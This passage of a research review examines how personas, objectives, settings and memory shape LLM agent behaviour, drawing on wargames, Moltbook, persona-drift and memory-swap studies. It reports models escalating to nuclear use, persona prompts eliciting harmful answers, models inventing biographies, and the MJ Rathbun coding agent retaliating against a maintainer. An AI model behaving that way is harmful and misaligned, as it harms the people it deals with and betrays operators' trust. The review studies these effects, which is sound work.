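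The 95% figure includes every game that reached limited nuclear use or any higher step on the scale, and two of those higher steps are threats rather than strikes. Random accidents could also raise a leader's choice by up to three steps. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times an accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into total war. Even so, no model chose any of the eight concession options in more than 300 turns.

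Personas alone can't explain the pattern, because the three models behaved very differently when playing the same two leaders. Payne found that each model kept its style in both roles. In the only game without nuclear use, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and went no further than nuclear signalling.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games but in all eight of its games with a deadline, where whoever held more territory at the end won. When it was behind on the last turn of one game, its reasoning included the line "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude's and Gemini's average level of escalation barely changed with a deadline. The deadline games also had different storylines, including threats of invasion and a coup, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that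 of the stakes.

Payne reported no games without the leaders' personas, so the 95% can't show how much the biographies, temperaments or ambitions contributed.

### A crisis that stayed peaceful until Red had an objective

League and Dawson (2026) expected the same result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* but at first didn't find it. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players ran Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states in a bitter border dispute.

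1. In the first version, the players set their own aims. They avoided war, although they did stage some nuclear demonstrations.
2. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found ways out, this time without demonstrations.
3. In the third, Red's instructions were to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The players used nuclear weapons.

Giving Red something to win made a visible difference, but giving it more weapons did not. This suggests that dangerous permissions may matter only when an agent has a reason to use them.

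League and Dawson acknowledge that three versions with a few runs each can't settle the cause. They don't name the models or make clear whether Red kept its new weapons in the third version. If it did, the war may have required both the weapons and the objective. They also didn't give Red a peaceful objective, such as keeping the border quiet for a year, so the effect could come from having any assigned objective or only from one that rules out compromise.

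League and Dawson's game also differed from Payne's in two ways. Payne's players had a set way to win and chose moves from a menu, while League and Dawson's players had no assigned goal at first and wrote their own moves. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

### Training text, model, objective or menu

One explanation for escalation in wargames is the text the models were trained on. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, to whom League and Dawson were replying, argue that writing about nuclear strategy covers coercion and deterrence much more than backing down. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar. League and Dawson saw a related pattern in a set of Napoleonic games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game. But models trained on such text also produced League and Dawson's peaceful games, so the training may shape how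 models fight a war without being enough to make them start one.

Payne puts more weight on the models themselves. The differences between models are hard to dismiss, since Rivera and colleagues and Payne both kept the roles the same and saw very different levels of violence. Safety training seems to matter too. In Rivera and colleagues' peaceful scenario, a version of GPT-4 without it chose nuclear attacks for about 7% of its actions. That model was also generally erratic, and once gave its reasoning as "blahblah blahblah blah". GPT-5.2 changed a lot when the games had deadlines, which a fixed disposition can't explain, though one that depends on the situation could.

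A menu might encourage escalation by offering the model a nuclear strike every turn. Ten of Payne's 30 options involved nuclear weapons, and a player writing its own moves might never have proposed some of them. But the menu also offered eight ways to make concessions, and the models never chose any of them, so they weren't simply picking whatever was available.

The form of the question affects whether some models will take part. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about launching nuclear weapons. All nine models took part when the launch was the top level on a scale of moves in an academic game. But launching also won that game outright, so the models had an incentive to choose it as well as a list of moves that included it.

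League and Dawson favour the objective as the explanation, and their third version is the most direct evidence for it. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, comparing menus against free moves and assigned goals against self-chosen ones. This would separate the effect of the menu from that of the goal, but it wouldn't test the effect of the training text, because a single model has only one training history.

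It would also be easy to add personality labels to the plan. Making Red's leader a pacifist in half the runs and aggressive in the other half would give eight conditions, or 400 games at 50 per condition. If pacifist leaders with the objective still used nuclear weapons, the case that objectives matter more than temperament would be much stronger than it is now.

### A temperament is not an ambition

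A personality label describes how a character tends to behave but doesn't specify what the character wants. An objective defines which outcomes count as success or failure, so it can lead to escalation more directly than a label does.

Suppose a tenant uses an agent to recover a deposit, and the landlord offers to return 80% of it. An agent told "You are combative" can accept the offer rudely, but one told "Get the whole deposit back" fails if it accepts, even if its persona is pleasant. It has to ask again, then perhaps threaten legal action and post a bad review, because each refusal rules out another of the milder options. The combative label might make each message nastier, but without the objective the agent may stop after one message.

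The wargames fit this account reasonably well. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, with the same models and crisis, extreme temperaments had no detectable effect, but a list of priorities did. Red's players started using nuclear weapons after receiving an objective that left no room for compromise. The main weakness is that no one has varied personality labels and objectives independently in a single experiment with current models.

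The distinction also isn't absolute. Words such as "uncooperative" and "angry" describe a temperament, yet they prevented almost every deal in the bargaining experiments. Those words bear directly on whether to agree, but "pacifist" bears just as directly on whether to open fire. This makes Lamparth and colleagues' result harder to explain and a repeat with newer models more worthwhile.

Backstories make it even harder to separate personality from objectives. Premier Beta's biography says he has staked his reputation on challenging the established order. This is written as a fact about his past, but it works as an objective because he would lose that reputation if he compromised. An operator could give an agent an ambition this way without noticing.

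In MJ Rathbun's persona file, "Don't stand down" works much like an objective, because the agent fails at it by accepting a closed pull request. "Your a scientific programming God!" gives the agent status but no particular goal. None of these wargames tested status separately from a goal, so they provide little evidence about whether the "God" line contributed to the attack.

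## Does the persona or the setting decide what an agent does?

Two experiments from 2026 seem to give opposite answers, but both can be right because they varied personas and settings to different degrees. Wilson and colleagues compared very different personas in one setting, the AI-agent social network Moltbook, and found that the persona file was the "dominant behavioral lever". In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) compared milder personas in three settings and found that the story around a task explained 5 to 31 times more of the variation in what agents did than their personas did.

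### Four persona files on Moltbook

Each Moltbook agent ran for a week, with a session about every 20 minutes. In every session it followed the same steps, which included answering comments on its own posts, reading the 25 newest posts and commenting on three that interested it. The agents with different personas and the agent with default settings all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Under their persona files, Contrarian had to offer the view nobody else had voiced, Explainer had to explain every idea in full, Mirror had to adopt the tone of whoever it was talking to, and Oracle had to speak rarely and briefly. The table compares these four agents with the default agent and with the four agents that had the default persona but a different model.

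| Agent | Words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities it posted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | 9 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Mirror | 84 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Explainer | 261 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | 122 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Default persona on Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Default persona on GPT-5.4 | 96 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Default persona on Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 | 16.3 | 5 |
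| Default persona on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 191 | 20.2 | 1 |

Disagreement varied by almost 30 points across personas, but by less than 7 across the four substitute models. Each condition had only one agent, so some of this variation could come from the threads that agent happened to read. But the Contrarian agent disagreed three times as often as the default agent over roughly 400 sessions, which is hard to attribute to chance.

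The personas mostly affected the behaviors mentioned in their files. Explainer's file has a lot about explaining and nothing about disagreeing, and Explainer wrote nearly three times as much as the default agent but disagreed about as often. Oracle's file bans questions, and Oracle asked none. So the experiment largely measured how well agents follow style instructions.

The word list behind these figures counts every "But" and "However", so a high count can reflect disagreement without hostility. Contrarian's file forbids hostility: "Never personally attack. Critique ideas, not agents." It also instructs the agent to get curious instead of defensive, and to admit it when somebody changes its mind. Contrarian hedged more and asked more questions than any other agent, which suggests it followed these instructions, but Wilson and colleagues didn't count insults or accusations.

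They also kept neuroticism low in all four personas, because they expected easily upset agents to behave erratically. That was sensible for their purposes, but it removed the trait that seems most likely to make an agent take a refusal personally.

All four agents on other models disagreed more than the default agent, but this could be due to either the model or the lack of reminders to follow their SOUL.md. The default agent received the same reminders as the agents with special personas, so the comparison between it and Contrarian is fair.

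This might matter for the four agents with different operating rules, whose reminder pointed to AGENTS.md. They all disagreed less than the default agent, at 4.8 to 7.0 phrases per 100 sentences, even though two of them had instructions to take positions in discussions. Wilson and colleagues attribute the drop to their changes to AGENTS.md. The reminder may also have caused it by directing attention away from the default SOUL.md, which invites an agent to have opinions.

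The persona had no special influence on how much an agent wandered. The agents with different personas posted in four to nine communities, and the agents with different rules posted in four to eleven. Ghost, the agent that posted in eleven, had no memory and had been told not to join new communities without careful thought. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without a memory can't form habits. The number of communities is only a rough measure of how much an agent strayed from its task, because looking around Moltbook was part of the job and an agent that posts more has more chances to post in a new community.

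### One investigation told as three stories

Wang and colleagues built one investigation game and gave it three stories. In the first, a student traces a disease outbreak on a tropical island. In the second, a support engineer looks for an IT fault. In the third, a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

All three had four stages and the same four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test and moving to another location. An agent could use each source only once per stage. Between stages, the software deleted everything in the conversation except the last answer.

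Each of the ten personas described a learning style, such as "methodical" or "confident", in about 80 words. With three models, seven scenarios per story and three runs of each combination, there were 1,890 sessions.

The story made a large difference. GPT-4o spent 29% of its actions talking in the medical story, 18% in the detective story and 6% in the IT story. The share spent reading rose across the same three stories, from 24% to 39% to 58%. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues think the models learned this in training, because medical writing is full of consultations and IT writing is full of documentation.

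They compared the story with the persona using eta squared (η²), the share of all the variation that one factor accounts for. In the invented example below, which has two stories and two personas, each figure is the share of an agent's actions that are talking.

| | Sociable persona | Solitary persona | Story average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical story | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| IT story | 15% | 5% | 10% |
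| Persona average | 30% | 20% | 25% |

1. The four agents differ from the overall average of 25% by +20, +10, −10 and −20 points. Squaring these numbers and adding them up gives 1,000, the total variation.
2. The story averages are 15 points above and below 25%. Four agents times 15² is 900, so η² for the story is 0.9.
3. The persona averages are 5 points above and below. Four times 5² is 100, so η² for the persona is 0.1.

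The story explains nine times as much of the variation as the persona does. But within the IT story, the sociable agent talks three times as much as the solitary one, a difference an operator would notice.

Now suppose the second story were also medical, and the two agents spent 43% and 33% of their actions talking in it. The persona would still make a ten-point difference, but it would explain 96% of the variation, because the amount of talking would hardly differ between the stories. Eta squared therefore depends on which settings and personas the researchers chose to compare. The finding of "5 to 31 times" holds for these three stories and ten learning styles, and different choices could give a very different ratio.

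It also covers only reading, talking and testing. For moving around, Llama's persona mattered slightly more than the story.

Personas had strong effects within a single story. In the IT story, the persona's η² reached 0.64 on average. In the medical story, Llama won between 0% and 100% of its games, depending on its persona. Moltbook was also a single setting, so these within-story results are the ones to compare with Contrarian and Oracle. Wilson and colleagues didn't vary the setting, so they couldn't have found an effect from it. They also chose personas to be as distinct as possible, while Wang and colleagues avoided personas that gave direct orders.

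A persona doesn't always matter in a single setting, though, as the island agents in *Is this machine playing?* showed when they lost theirs.

### Orders didn't cancel the story

Wang and colleagues argue that the models weren't sensibly adapting to each story, for example by reading more in an IT investigation because the answers are in the documents. They point out that the habits a story encouraged were often correlated with failure. In the medical story, GPT-4o did worse the more it talked (a correlation of −0.29). But Llama did slightly better the more it talked, and reading in the IT story was correlated with success for all three models. The correlation for GPT-4o also can't show that talking caused the failures, because an agent that was already stuck may have talked more.

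Their other two checks are more convincing. In one, they replaced the names of the actions with codes such as ACTION_BETA. GPT-4o's share of talking in the medical story rose from 31% to 52%, so the story's effect didn't depend on the word "talk". This test had only seven sessions per story.

In the other, they ordered GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions one type. The order raised that type's share of actions in eight of nine combinations of order and story. Even so, under the same order, that share differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories. An operator's rule can change what an agent does without removing the influence of the setting.

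### Personas that carry over

Operators often reuse a persona, so it matters whether an agent that is stubborn about code will also be stubborn about refunds. Wang and colleagues measured this with a consistency index. For each story, they calculated how far each persona's behaviour was above or below the average of all ten personas, then checked whether the pattern was the same in the other stories.

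Suppose a persona that likes conversation produces these results, in standard deviations from the average:

| Story | Talking | Reading | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| IT | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Detective | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The medical and IT patterns are identical, so their correlation is 1. The detective pattern has a correlation of 0.5 with each. The index is the average of the three correlations, about 0.67. If the agent had talked less and read more than average in the detective story (−1, +1, 0), the index would have been −0.33. The real index used 16 features of behaviour instead of three.

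The sociable persona was the most consistent, averaging 0.44 across the three models. Its description includes "prefers learning through conversation", and talking is an available action in every story. The big-picture persona was the least consistent, at −0.13. No available action corresponds to seeing the big picture, so the model has to interpret the trait in each story, and the story can influence that interpretation.

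To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues rewrote the sociable persona without words such as "conversation" and "discussion". The new version "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". With GPT-4o, the persona's consistency fell from 0.22 to 0.01, the 95% fall the paper reports.

That figure sounds more dramatic than it is, because the starting score of 0.22 was already low. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the scores came out above 0.33. The rewrite is also full of jargon, which may be why GPT-4o followed it less. A plainer version, such as "likes to reach a shared understanding with others", would have been a better test.

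They repeated the experiment with a persona whose goal was to examine every source once, and its consistency fell by 57%, from 0.86 to 0.37. This is a bigger drop from a much higher starting point. However, a table elsewhere in the paper gives the same persona a consistency of about zero with GPT-4o, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Adding action words wouldn't necessarily help either, because the number in a description didn't reliably predict how well the persona carried over. The persona about examining every source contains four, but they apply to every kind of action and so don't favour any. A persona that skims and moves on contains none from the researchers' list, yet it was the second most consistent across the combined results from GPT-OSS-120B and the other models.

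The wording of a persona clearly affects whether it carries over. Weaker evidence suggests that action words are the reason, but all of it comes from investigation games in which nobody refused the agent anything.

### Describing a trait without acting on it

A model can describe itself as having a trait without acting that way. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models an agreeable persona and then a personality questionnaire. To test how easily the models gave in to a user, they also had each model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposite opinion and let it change its answer.

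The researchers then tested how well each result predicted whether a model had the persona. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the agreeableness questionnaire multiplied the odds that it did by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95). The same increase in giving in to the user multiplied the odds by only 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03). The persona was therefore easy to detect from how the models described themselves but very hard to detect from what they did.

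The result depended somewhat on how the researchers wrote the persona, with the coefficient for giving in ranging from −0.05 to 0.32 across three ways of writing it. The test also covered only one form of agreeable behaviour, and a kind person can hold firm on a moral question. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but none that reason at length before answering.

Newer studies have found a similar gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave when no persona is assigned. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into realistic situations and found that 25 models' questionnaire answers poorly predicted their behaviour in those situations. Researchers had often blamed the gap on questionnaires designed for people, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* (Contreras, 2026) used one designed for language models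 and still found the gap. On one trait related to helpfulness, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models, but only at 0.18 with ratings by people.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), however, found that when models answered a detailed questionnaire in the same session as the task, their answers predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions, the answers no longer predicted whether models gave in to users, though they still predicted some other behaviours. This may be because a model's answers stay in the text it is continuing, so it acts consistently with them. Something similar may have happened in the punishment game, where asking models about their emotions made them punish more.

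An operator therefore can't learn much by asking an agent whether it would retaliate against a maintainer. A better test would be to reject the agent's work and see what it does.

### Turning a character into rules

In the conquest game PERIL, Licato and colleagues found that described characters shaped an agent's moves more predictably when the model first answered a questionnaire in character than when it set its priorities directly.

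A fixed formula turned the questionnaire answers into a weight between 0 and 100 for each priority, with 5 as the default. For example, if a character's answers earned half the possible points for attacking weaker neighbours, that priority got a weight of about 29. A move that satisfied only that priority was nearly six times as likely as a move that satisfied only one with the default weight.

After 1,225 games in the first questionnaire run with GPT-4o, a geopolitical strategist ranked first and a small child laughing at a street performer ranked last. A person with a fear of throwing things away ranked fifth. The correlation between how strategic a persona sounded and how well it played was 0.49 and 0.40 in the two questionnaire runs, but only 0.08 and 0.05 when the model set the weights directly.

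However, the direct personas' rankings were more similar from one run to the next, with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the questionnaire players. So the descriptions did change how the direct personas played, but not in the way their wording would suggest. The questionnaire players' moves made sense partly because the researchers had decided which answers should raise which priorities.

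A newer experiment, *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), compares traits and rules more directly. It simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of a spinal disease. The researchers generated the medical evidence for each case once and reused it, changing only the personas of the chair, who made the decision, and the deputy.

Each persona had two versions. One was a set of rules for what the chair should do, such as ruling quickly or involving the family. The other described only the chair's temperament and motives, and didn't mention tests, treatment or families. One line in the autocratic chair's traits, that disagreement can feel like "a challenge to you personally", is close to an instruction to take things personally.

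| What the chair did | No persona | Persona written as rules | Persona written as traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic: decided to operate now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
| Autocratic: included a backup plan | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Autocratic: left warning signs unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Avoidant: decided to operate now | 57% | 2% | 15% |
| Avoidant: involved the family in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

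The trait descriptions, which named no medical action, kept 57% of the autocratic persona's effect on operating now and 76% of the avoidant persona's. This counts against any strong version of the action-word theory. It also shows that the gap between describing a trait and acting on it isn't universal.

But traits alone didn't reproduce the behaviour that would break a norm of good medical practice. The autocratic chair's description included a tendency to stop weighing evidence once it had a view, yet it ignored no more warning signs than a chair without a persona. Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress such behaviour. A simpler explanation is that several of the rules explicitly required it, such as the rule that the avoidant chair shift the decision onto the family.

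The chair's persona also mattered more than its model. In ten of the cases, switching the chair and deputy from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT-5.6 Terra changed the rate of operating now by 3 to 20 percentage points, while the autocratic and avoidant personas changed it by 30 to 57 points. As with Moltbook, the personas differed sharply within a single setting, so a large persona effect is unsurprising. The researchers didn't measure whether the chair became rude or defensive when the deputy disagreed.

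### Three lines from the Rathbun file

Nobody has tested whether these findings apply to MJ Rathbun, the coding agent that attacked a maintainer, so the following is only an inference. It uses three lines from the persona file that The Shamblog published.

"Your a scientific programming God!" gives the agent a status without telling it to do anything. If personas carry over mainly through actions, the effect of this line should vary with the setting. It might make the agent more confident when looking for bugs and more contemptuous when someone rejects its work. The hospital experiment suggests the line could still have had some effect, because the autocratic traits changed decisions without specifying an action.

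The line "Push back when necessary" comes soon after "Don't stand down". An agent can push back wherever it can reply, so the line should apply to refunds or newsletters as well as code reviews. But it doesn't specify how to push back. An agent with only a comment box would have to argue there, while Rathbun also had a blog and an order to use it often.

"Don't be an asshole" is a restraint, but it doesn't specify any action to avoid. Contrarian's rule to criticise ideas and not agents is much more specific. An agent following a rule like that could still have complained about matplotlib's policy but couldn't have published claims about Scott Shambaugh's insecurity.

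An experimenter could check this by rewriting one line at a time, such as replacing "Push back when necessary" with "You value conviction", or "Don't be an asshole" with "Never write about anyone's motives". They could then test each version on a rejected pull request, a refused refund and a declined article. If the inference is right, removing "Push back" should reduce arguing in all three settings, while removing "God" should matter in only some.

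## How personas fade or take over in long interactions

Researchers use "persona drift" for two opposite changes in a model's character over a long interaction. An assigned character can fade, so a model told to be a vampire gradually goes back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. A model can also move away from its default Assistant character, even if nobody assigned it a persona.

An agent like MJ Rathbun would become milder over time if its assigned persona faded. If the model's default persona weakens instead, even an agent with no persona file could become harder to predict.

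### Characters that fade

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds, longer than almost any real chat with a language model. The persona stayed in the system prompt throughout.

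There were two kinds of conversation. In persona-directed ones, the user interviewed the character, for example by asking about its favourite book. In goal-oriented ones, the user asked for something practical, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and placed the text up to each cut before standard test questions. To see how Lestat handled a dangerous request halfway through, they gave the model the persona, the first 50 or so rounds and then the request. They could compare this answer with the one the model gave when no conversation came before the request.

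The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, but more in the goal-oriented ones. The models lost the characters' knowledge and manner of speech, and they broke role more often. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the characters' traits and towards those of the same model without a persona. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the characters from the default model. The characters also faded in larger models, but less.

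This also affected safety. At the start, models with personas answered more dangerous requests than the default did, and they refused more harmless ones. As the conversations went on, they refused more of the dangerous requests and became more like the default. When a user first asked Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, how to kill someone as painfully as possible, it discussed pressure points in character. After 102 rounds, it refused the same request. In the interviews, the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

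If combativeness fades in the same way, an agent with a combative persona would be most likely to attack early in a session. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested traits closer to combativeness by telling three models to be sarcastic or cold. They replayed the same 100 scripts to every model, each with 100 user messages, and a judge model rated the replies on seven-point scales. The table shows how far each model's ratings were from its ratings with no persona.

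| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

The sarcasm's effect fell by more than half in two models but barely fell in Gemini, so an operator can't rely on a long conversation to soften an abrasive persona. In a separate test, Gemini was the only one of the three models to accept a deliberately cruel persona, and it did so in all 100 trials.

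The main weakness of both studies as evidence about quarrels is that the user's messages were fixed in advance, so nobody responded to the model's sarcasm. A real user might have insulted the model back, and a model that mirrors hostile users, as Grok did, might then have stayed abrasive longer.

### Why a long conversation weakens a persona

The usual explanation for why personas fade is dilution, meaning that the persona file becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. A file of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) makes up half the text when the conversation is also 500 tokens long, but less than 1% after 60,000. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) traces this idea to a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who saw drift within eight rounds and suggested that models pay less attention to the system prompt in longer conversations. The model's own replies probably contribute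 too, since a bland answer becomes an example for later ones.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that goal-oriented conversations weakened the characters more even when they controlled for the number of tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation. Questions about a character seem to help maintain it. A quarrel could therefore either weaken a persona or help maintain it, because it can include both tasks, such as "Please fix the test on line 40," and challenges that are close to interview questions about the agent's persona, such as "Why should we accept code from you?" However, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which instructions to debate made the personas of interacting agents less stable.

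Persona fading may matter less for an OpenClaw agent than for a chatbot in one long conversation. Each new session starts with the persona file and no long conversation behind it, so the character should mostly recover. But the agent's notes also carry over, and they can include a record of the last argument.

### Movement away from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the opposite change in the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used a model's internal activity to measure how close it was to its default character at any moment, much as other researchers have done for emotions.

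1. They chose 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive. They wrote five prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. They kept the answers in which the model actually played the role and averaged its internal activity over them. This produced a long list of numbers for each role. Roles that a model could play either fully or partly got two lists.
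3. They looked for the direction along which these lists differed most. In all three models, roles such as evaluator and reviewer were at one end, and fantastical ones such as bard and ghost were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the evaluator's end.
4. They subtracted the average for all fully played roles from the average for the default Assistant. The result is the Assistant Axis.

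Any reply then gets a single number on this axis. A lower number means the model is less like its default, but it doesn't show which character has replaced it.

Qwen invented biographies when its activity was pushed away from the Assistant end of the axis. When it had the role of a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After the push, it said it was "Alex Carter", a developer with more than ten years of experience. As an economist, it claimed to come from São Paulo. Kyle at HurumoAI similarly invented a Stanford degree, so a made-up past may partly be a sign that a model has moved away from its default, though nobody measured this in Kyle's case.

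To see whether ordinary conversations could cause such movement, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, running 100 on each of four subjects. They assigned no persona. The models stayed near the default when helping with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The researchers also sorted the individual messages. Bounded tasks, technical questions and requests for edits kept the models in their usual character. The models moved away from it in response to emotional disclosures and to demands that they describe their own experience or stop "performing" their constraints.

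The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, so drift was not only gradual. It explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information. It moved further from the default when the user asked about its background and came back when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After enough requests for explanations, it refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. A maintainer might similarly calm an agent by giving it a small, concrete task, but this is untested.

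### Limiting the movement

The model's distance from its default Assistant persona was moderately correlated with how often it gave harmful answers. Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations with different roles and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between the model's position after the opening and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

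The researchers then tried to keep the models near the default with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If *h* is the model's activity at one layer, *v* the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the minimum, the rule is:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position. Suppose the minimum is 5. At position 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. At position 3, the smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds 2 units of *v* and raises the position to 5. The rest of the activity stays the same.

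Lu and colleagues set the minimum close to the Assistant's typical position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that assigned a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

This is a good result, but it leaves a lot of harm. Without capping, such prompts worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still let roughly a quarter to a third succeed. The researchers also used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. An operator who rents a model through a company's interface can't use the method, because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

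### Real coding sessions

Rathbun was a coding agent, so the finding that coding keeps a model near its default matters here. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, give some reason to doubt that it holds for long sessions. They collected 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, most of them software projects, with up to 2,484 user turns each. At several points in each session, they copied the conversation so far, asked the model an unrelated question and discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after an equal amount of meaningless filler.

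In a test based on one very long session, 17 of 23 models became less like the usual assistant by at least 0.3 points on a three-point scale. For example, a model might say it has no favourite programming language after filler, but choose Python and praise it after a real session. The change appeared early and didn't keep growing. Compaction, in which the software shortens the conversation to save space, didn't reliably remove it. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause wasn't the history of one particular project.

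The size of the effect is very uncertain. Across 57 sessions, the main judge model measured an average change of 0.165 points, but five judges disagreed even about its direction. They agreed more about which models changed most. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly changed.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Lu and colleagues measured internal activity over a few simulated turns, while Ding and colleagues measured whether a model would express preferences and opinions after hours of real work. A coding agent may become more willing to talk as if it had a personality, for example by naming a favourite programming language, but this doesn't show that it becomes hostile or would attack a maintainer.

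### Agents with somebody else's memories

An agent's notes persist across sessions, so they may shape its character as much as its persona file does. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues tested this in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) by swapping memories between agents. They put fifty agents running on the same Qwen model in a simulated world with a public feed, private messages and group chats. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memory, but none had an assigned goal. In one world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona.

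The researchers saved copies of the agents at regular intervals. They then gave some copies another agent's memory or persona and tested them on 40 tasks, which produced 105 measurements of behaviour. On the resulting scale, 0 is the centre of the ordinary agents' results and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result. The mixed agents' scores are averages over twenty pairings.

| Persona | Memory | Distance from the ordinary centre |
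|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Mixed agents with the authoritarian memory ended up 59% of the way from the ordinary agents' 0.19 to the authoritarian agent's 0.90, and those with the authoritarian persona ended up 53%. The paper puts both at about 60%, apparently counting from zero. Memory had only a slightly larger effect, and the balance between memory and persona might differ with another character, since all twenty pairings used the same authoritarian agent.

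Persona and memory also aren't really separate, because the authoritarian agent chose what to write down, so its notes partly repeat its persona in the form of experiences.

Alisch and colleagues also restarted a world after two agents had exchanged both their memories and their conversation histories. The authoritarian agent had already gone silent by then, and the ordinary agent behaved the same way from its next turn. It took no action for 24 hours, while an unaltered copy of it took 49 actions. In another exchange, between two active agents, one sent 1,148 directed messages instead of 53 and wrote to many of the other agent's old contacts. An agent's history can therefore outweigh its persona, although no agent in these examples inherited a feud.

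### Rereading the record of a quarrel

Suppose Rathbun's operator had deleted "Don't stand down" from the persona file after the attack but left the agent's notes alone. If the notes described the maintainer as prejudiced and included a plan to document future incidents, the agent would have started its next session with a milder persona but with notes that were still hostile to the maintainer. The swapping experiment suggests its behaviour would have changed only partly. An agent that can edit its persona file could also have copied the grievance back into it.

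Gemini's notes in the AI Village show how an agent can keep adding to a grievance until it dominates the record. A single quarrel left at that, among weeks of notes about bug fixes, would presumably matter less than a memory that is authoritarian throughout.

Experiments with repeated games show the effect of a bad record more directly. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play up to 500 rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating and betraying are like splitting and stealing in the split-or-steal game. They varied how many past rounds the players could see. A longer record reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see the last two rounds, but in 21% when it could see the last eighty.

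Much of the problem came from what the record contained. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds of a trust game with invented cooperative ones, all five models they tested became much more cooperative. This was sensible, since a partner with such a record deserves more trust. The result suggests that an operator could calm an agent by editing its notes, but falsifying them would leave the agent badly prepared for a partner who really is hostile.

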